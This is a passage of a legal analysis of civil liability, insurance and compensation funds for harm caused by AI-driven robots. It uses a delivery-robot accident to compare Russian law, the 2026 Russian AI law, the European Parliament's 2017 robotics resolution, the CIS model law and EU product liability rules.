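If both companies are at fault and solvent, the cyclist can receive the full sum under any of the three rules, but the rules differ in what the cyclist has to prove. Under Article 1079, the cyclist has to prove the loss and that the robot caused it, and the two companies can argue about the brake and the update afterwards. Under Article 11, the cyclist would have had to argue those points as part of the claim, and would have lost up to 1,400,000 roubles by failing to prove what the developer should have known.

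When nobody is at fault, liability for the whole 2,000,000 roubles depends on whether the robot is a source of increased danger. The chain chose to put robots on the street and profits from them, which is a reason to make it pay even for an accident it could not have prevented. This may seem harsh, especially as the chain cannot blame the developer and may have no contractual right to reimbursement, but it can spread the cost in a way the cyclist cannot. If it makes 200,000 deliveries a year, charging 10 roubles more per delivery for one year would cover the loss.

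The result would be different if the robot had hit a moving car. Cars are sources of increased danger, and under Article 1079, when possessors of such sources harm each other, liability depends on fault. If the robot were also a source of increased danger, a driver whose car it damaged could not rely on strict liability, but an injured passenger still could.

### The adopted law and the Supreme Court's review

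Article 11 never became law. Sukhanov reports that on 23 April 2026 the presidential council that reviews civil legislation concluded it could not support the bill. By 22 June, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), the drafters had removed responsibility for the results of neural networks from the text and left it to later subordinate acts. The State Duma adopted the bill on 8 July under a new title, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Russian Federation". Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the removal of the liability provisions, among other changes, to the council's criticism.

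The president signed the law, and the official portal published it on 26 July (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). Its first provisions took effect on 1 September (ПРАЙМ, *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ* ["AI Regulation Provisions Take Effect in Russia on 1 September"], 2026). Others take effect on 1 March 2027.

The adopted law is also much narrower than the March draft. It concerns large foundation models, which Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) describes as having at least one billion parameters and being able to perform many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Denuo notes that the law does not cover specialised systems or computer vision. It might therefore not have covered the software that steers a delivery robot, even if the liability rules had been kept.

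Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma's information policy committee, defended the short framework law as a deliberate choice. The state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* quotes him in *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) ("The State Duma Has Adopted a Law on Artificial Intelligence") as saying that Russia must not lose the global technological race. In the same article, Roman Mezentsev, an independent IT expert, complained that the industry still needed to know whether the user, the company that introduced the AI or the developer of the foundation model pays when a model's hallucination causes damage.

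In *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) expected the first subordinate acts in autumn 2026. Such acts can set safety standards, which would help a court decide whether a developer was careless. But they are poorly suited to setting the main liability rule, because under Article 1064 only a statute can impose liability without fault. Unless the Duma returns to the subject, the cyclist's claim depends on how courts apply the Civil Code.

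The Supreme Court may give those courts some guidance. Its chief justice, Igor Krasnov, ordered Russia's first review of court cases involving AI, according to KKMP's *The Supreme Court will compile a summary of case law*. The review covers topics from deepfakes to judges' own use of AI, and focuses particularly on compensation for harm caused by AI decisions and on who the defendant should be. In July 2026, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported that a large-scale analysis of AI in court proceedings was still under way. Since the list in Article 1079 is open, the Supreme Court could confirm, without waiting for the Duma, that delivery robots meet its 2010 test.

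## Insurance, compensation funds and the foreign models

Article 1079 can give the injured cyclist a claim against the restaurant chain, but the cyclist will recover little if the chain has no money. Insurance and compensation funds address this problem. The European Parliament proposed both in its resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, which Morhat analysed the following year.

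The resolution had no direct legal effect. According to Out-Law's *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation on legal questions about robotics and AI foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years. Vasilyev and Vasilyeva (2019) noted in their critical review of the resolution, *Этические и правовые аспекты робототехники* ("Ethical and Legal Aspects of Robotics"), that its drafters were cautious about liability for harm caused by robots.

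### The European Parliament's scheme

Paragraph 56 of the resolution keeps responsibility with humans for the time being. According to Agibalova, once the responsible parties are identified, their shares depend on the instructions they gave the robot and on how autonomous it actually was. The more a robot can learn or act by itself, and the longer its training lasted, the more responsibility its trainer bears.

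This makes sense for a household robot whose owner teaches it new tasks, because longer teaching gives the owner more influence over what it does. It makes less sense for a developer who spends six more months training a delivery robot on icy roads, because the extra training probably makes the robot safer yet increases the developer's share of any loss. The paragraph is also unclear about whether the victim must collect each share separately or whether the shares matter only when the defendants divide the loss among themselves.

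The next three paragraphs deal with money:

- Paragraph 57 proposes compulsory insurance, on the model of car insurance, where a robot's autonomy makes it hard to identify the responsible person.
- Paragraph 58 adds a fund for damage that insurance does not cover.
- Paragraph 59 would limit the liability of a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into a fund or joins the others in taking out insurance. It also contains the proposals for electronic personality and for the register, in which an individual number would link each robot to its fund.

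Parliament left open whether one fund should serve all smart robots or each category should have its own. Under paragraph 52, the law should not restrict compensation merely because the harm came from a non-human agent. This is in some tension with the cap on liability discussed in paragraph 59, which can also restrict compensation.

Some critics wanted to replace the phrase "liability of robots" with "subsidiary liability". According to Agibalova, they believed that only individuals should be liable, with the help of insurance. Taken literally, that would exempt companies, which is surely not what they meant. They objected to the electronic person, and the rest of the scheme works without one.

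### A claim from accident to payment

Suppose Russia had adopted the scheme before the delivery robot hit the cyclist, whose loss is 2,000,000 roubles. The chain's policy covers up to 1,500,000 roubles per accident, and both the chain and the developer pay into the fund. The claim might proceed as follows:

1. The cyclist reads the registration number on the robot and looks up its fund in the register. A sensible register would also name the insurer.
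2. The cyclist claims from the insurer, which accepts that the chain is liable and pays 1,500,000 roubles.
3. The cyclist asks the fund for the remaining 500,000.
4. The insurer and the fund try to recover part of the money from the developer, whose training of the robot contributed to the accident.

The second step depends on the liability rule. Liability insurance pays what the insured person owes, so if liability requires fault and the chain was not at fault, the insurer owes nothing. Compulsory liability insurance therefore still requires a choice between Articles 1064 and 1079. A legislature could instead require accident insurance, which covers the victim's loss whether or not anyone is liable.

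The third step depends on what "not covered by insurance" means. A narrow reading would include only accidents without a valid policy, and a broad one would also include losses above the policy limit. On the narrow reading, the cyclist gets nothing from the fund.

Limited liability could then leave the cyclist worse off than under the present Code. If contributing to the fund caps the chain's liability at 1,500,000 roubles, the cyclist loses 500,000 that the chain could afford to pay and would owe under Article 1079. A cap is much easier to defend if the fund must pay everything above it and has enough money to do so.

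### Premiums and incentives for care

Insurers price car policies from long records of accidents, but a new kind of robot has no such record. If one delivery robot in 2,000 injures someone each year, at an average cost of 2,000,000 roubles, the insurer needs 1,000 roubles per robot per year to cover claims. If the rate is one in 100, it needs 20,000 roubles. Even observing 300 robots for a year without injuring anyone would only rule out rates above about one in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level.

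More experience helps insurers less with robots than with cars, since a software update may change a robot's behaviour and make the old figures misleading. A faulty update could also cause many accidents at once by introducing the same mistake in many robots, whereas human drivers do not all start making the same mistake at the same time. If an insurer collected 4,000 roubles a year for each of 5,000 robots, it would receive 20 million, but a single faulty update that caused 50 accidents like the cyclist's would cost it 100 million.

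The insurer can respond with high premiums, low limits or a refusal to insure. When insurance is compulsory, a refusal amounts to a ban on the robot. A fund could cover risks that no insurer will take, although its managers would have no better data than insurers for setting contributions.

It also matters who pays for the insurance. The restaurant chain is the obvious buyer because it is easy to find and knows how many robots it uses. But the developer has more control over whether the robot is safe. If the chain pays the premiums, the developer has a reason to improve the robot only if insurers charge less for safer models or recover their losses from careless developers. Making the developer pay would fix this but would be impractical for software that volunteers publish for free.

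Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care because the insurer pays for the accident. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer and charging more after a claim. If the chain had to pay the first 200,000 roubles itself, it would still have a reason to repair the worn brake. A fund with flat contributions has no such mechanism, so a careful developer pays as much as a careless one. Separate funds for different categories of robot would stop makers of vacuum cleaners from subsidising makers of delivery robots, but a careless maker of delivery robots would still benefit from its competitors' caution.

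Limited liability is the most doubtful part of the scheme because a developer whose liability is capped has less to gain from preventing the worst accidents. Parliament could have reduced the problem by denying the cap to anyone who was grossly negligent.

### Morhat's use of foreign models

Morhat analysed the European Parliament's rules in his April 2018 article on the electronic person. According to the abstract in Legal Studies, he warned of the risks of creating robots to serve humanity. He expected the regimes needing review to include liability, the rules for trading bots and a "protection regime" for electronic persons. The last item may mean that he was more interested in Parliament's idea of a new legal status than in its arrangements for paying victims. The abstract does not mention insurance or funds.

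The November article does not mention them either, and it does not compare foreign liability rules. Morhat names China and Japan among the countries that had adopted the first specialised documents on AI, and says the United States and the European Union were drafting their own. He uses these examples to show that the subject was topical.

Morhat also did not recommend compulsory insurance or a compensation fund for Russia. He advised leaving most of the law unchanged for the time being, which in effect ruled out both, because each would have needed new legislation. Companies could still insure themselves voluntarily.

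Morhat did assess a foreign academic model in his work on authorship. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Xiaoqiong Liu had proposed a model with many players who contribute to an AI unit's inventions:

- programmers;
- suppliers of data;
- the people who test and adjust the system;
- its owners;
- its operators;
- the public or the state;
- investors;
- the AI unit itself.

He thought this was the least satisfactory approach because most of these contributions were too small and dividing the income would leave each participant with very little.

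His objection applies even more strongly to liability, although he did not raise it there. If the eight players shared the cyclist's loss equally, each would owe 250,000 roubles. To recover the full amount, the cyclist would have to claim against all eight, including a robot with no property and, on one reading, the general public. Joint and several liability would avoid this.

Morhat thought that each of the other models of authorship had advantages and faults, and that the right one depended on the situation. He called this approach multimodal. Applied to liability, it might mean compulsory insurance for delivery robots and the ordinary fault rule for spelling checkers. Morhat did not propose this scheme, though it would be sensible.

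### Compulsory insurance in Russian experiments

Russia introduced compulsory insurance for some uses of AI about six years after Morhat's article. The requirement applies within experimental legal regimes, which a 2020 federal law created for digital innovations. In these regimes, companies, sole traders or public bodies may test new technology under special rules that depart from the general law only as far as the project requires. Each regime has a programme that sets its participants, territory and duration.

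Battakhov and Ovchinnikova (2024) give two regimes as examples in *Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта* ("Civil Liability Insurance for Harm Caused by the Introduction of Artificial Intelligence"). One lets medical providers make wider use of remote consultations and monitoring, and the other allows transport services that use highly automated vehicles in certain regions.

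Insurance for harm to other people's life, health or property has been compulsory under these regimes since 5 January 2025, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025). If an AI system harms a person or damages the property of a person or legal entity, the regulatory body must set up a commission to establish how it happened. The commission's conclusion may lead the authorities to suspend a participant's status in the experiment.

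Battakhov and Ovchinnikova add that the commission considers the nature and extent of the harm, its possible causes and the measures needed to prevent more of it. This could help victims, who otherwise have to reconstruct an accident from the defendant's logs. But compensation still follows the general rules of the Civil Code, so the commission's findings help a victim mainly as evidence. A regulator with an interest in the experiment's success might also choose a sympathetic commission.

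The 2024 amendments that introduced the insurance did not clearly identify who is liable for AI harm. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova see this as a particular problem because of Article 931 of the Civil Code, on liability insurance. A participant may insure its own liability or someone else's, such as the developer's, but the policy is useful only if it covers whoever is found liable. If a clinic insures only its own liability and a court holds the developer of its diagnostic program liable for a patient's injury, the clinic's insurer owes nothing, and the patient's compensation depends on whether the developer can pay. One solution is to require a single policy that covers the participant, the developer and anyone else a court might hold liable.

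Another weakness is that each regime's programme, rather than the statute, sets the insured events, the sums insured and the payment procedure. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova want these terms in legislation because the insurance is compulsory for participants. They present this mainly as a protection for participants, but victims need it at least as much. A policy limited to 100,000 roubles would satisfy a badly drafted programme but cover only a twentieth of the cyclist's loss. A single statutory limit for both telemedicine and driverless lorries would suit neither very well, so the statute could set a minimum and let each programme raise it.

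Battakhov and Ovchinnikova would also extend the rules to environmental damage. This seems reasonable for an agricultural drone that sprays a river, where there may be no injured person to bring a claim.

The Russian scheme is much narrower than Parliament's. It requires the restaurant chain to insure its robots only if it operates them in an experimental regime, and it does not include a general compensation fund. One advantage of this narrow scope is that regulators and insurers can collect accident data from a few supervised projects before anyone decides whether to make insurance compulsory for robots in general.

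### The first policy for a humanoid robot

Outside the experiments, a Russian insurer has issued the country's first liability policy for the owner of a humanoid robot. The law firm KKMP, in *The market reacts with fear to the arrival of robots*, describes the policy as ordinary liability insurance for a new source of risk. It points out that insurers don't have enough operating statistics for humanoid robots or an established practice for settling claims.

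It is also uncertain how the owner, the manufacturer and the software developer would share liability, and whether an insurer that has paid the victim could take over the victim's claim against someone else who is liable (subrogation). If a software defect caused the injury, subrogation lets the insurer recover its payment from the developer, which restores some of the developer's incentive to be careful. This works only if the victim had a claim against the developer.

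KKMP predicts that insurers will start selling combined policies, because the same incident can injure a bystander, damage the robot and stop production. Such policies would be convenient for owners, but keeping the liability cover separate would be important for victims, so that the owner's repair bill does not use up the money for their injuries.

### The model law of the CIS

The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) is an organisation of former Soviet republics, including Russia. Its Interparliamentary Assembly drafts model laws to make national rules more alike, but these laws do not bind the member states (Tereschenko and Tokolov, 2025, *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*). The assembly adopted a model law on AI technologies on 18 April 2025.

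According to Bogustov (2026), in *Trends in the development of tort law and the model legislation*, Article 15 of this law imposes strict liability for harm from high-risk AI and makes owners, developers and operators jointly and severally liable. Article 36 calls for compulsory liability insurance for high-risk activities. If the delivery robot counted as high-risk, the cyclist could claim all 2,000,000 roubles from the developer without proving fault.

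Bogustov argues that the model law adapts familiar rules and shows that AI does not need an entirely new system of liability. He is right that the individual rules are familiar, since lawyers already use all of them for other dangers. But holding three parties strictly liable together goes well beyond what Russian courts can do under Article 1079, so Russia would need legislation to adopt it.

### Present EU law

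The EU did not enact Parliament's scheme. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025 after the member states and Parliament failed to agree. In *Суб'єкти цивільно-правової відповідальності за шкоду, завдану з використанням штучного інтелекту* ("Subjects of Civil Liability for Harm Caused with the Use of Artificial Intelligence"), Michurin (2025) compares EU and Ukrainian law and finds that some scholars place AI harm under the rules on sources of increased danger, some treat it as a special tort and others apply the general rules.

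The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale, though not every harmful behaviour that a robot learns is a defect.

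The visitor with the broken leg would be better off under this directive than under Article 1095 of the Russian Code, because an injured person can claim even if a company bought the robot for business. However, the directive gives manufacturers one defence that Article 1098 lacks. Unless a member state has excluded it, they can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

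The directive does not make insurance compulsory. It permits, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot find a liable or solvent defendant.
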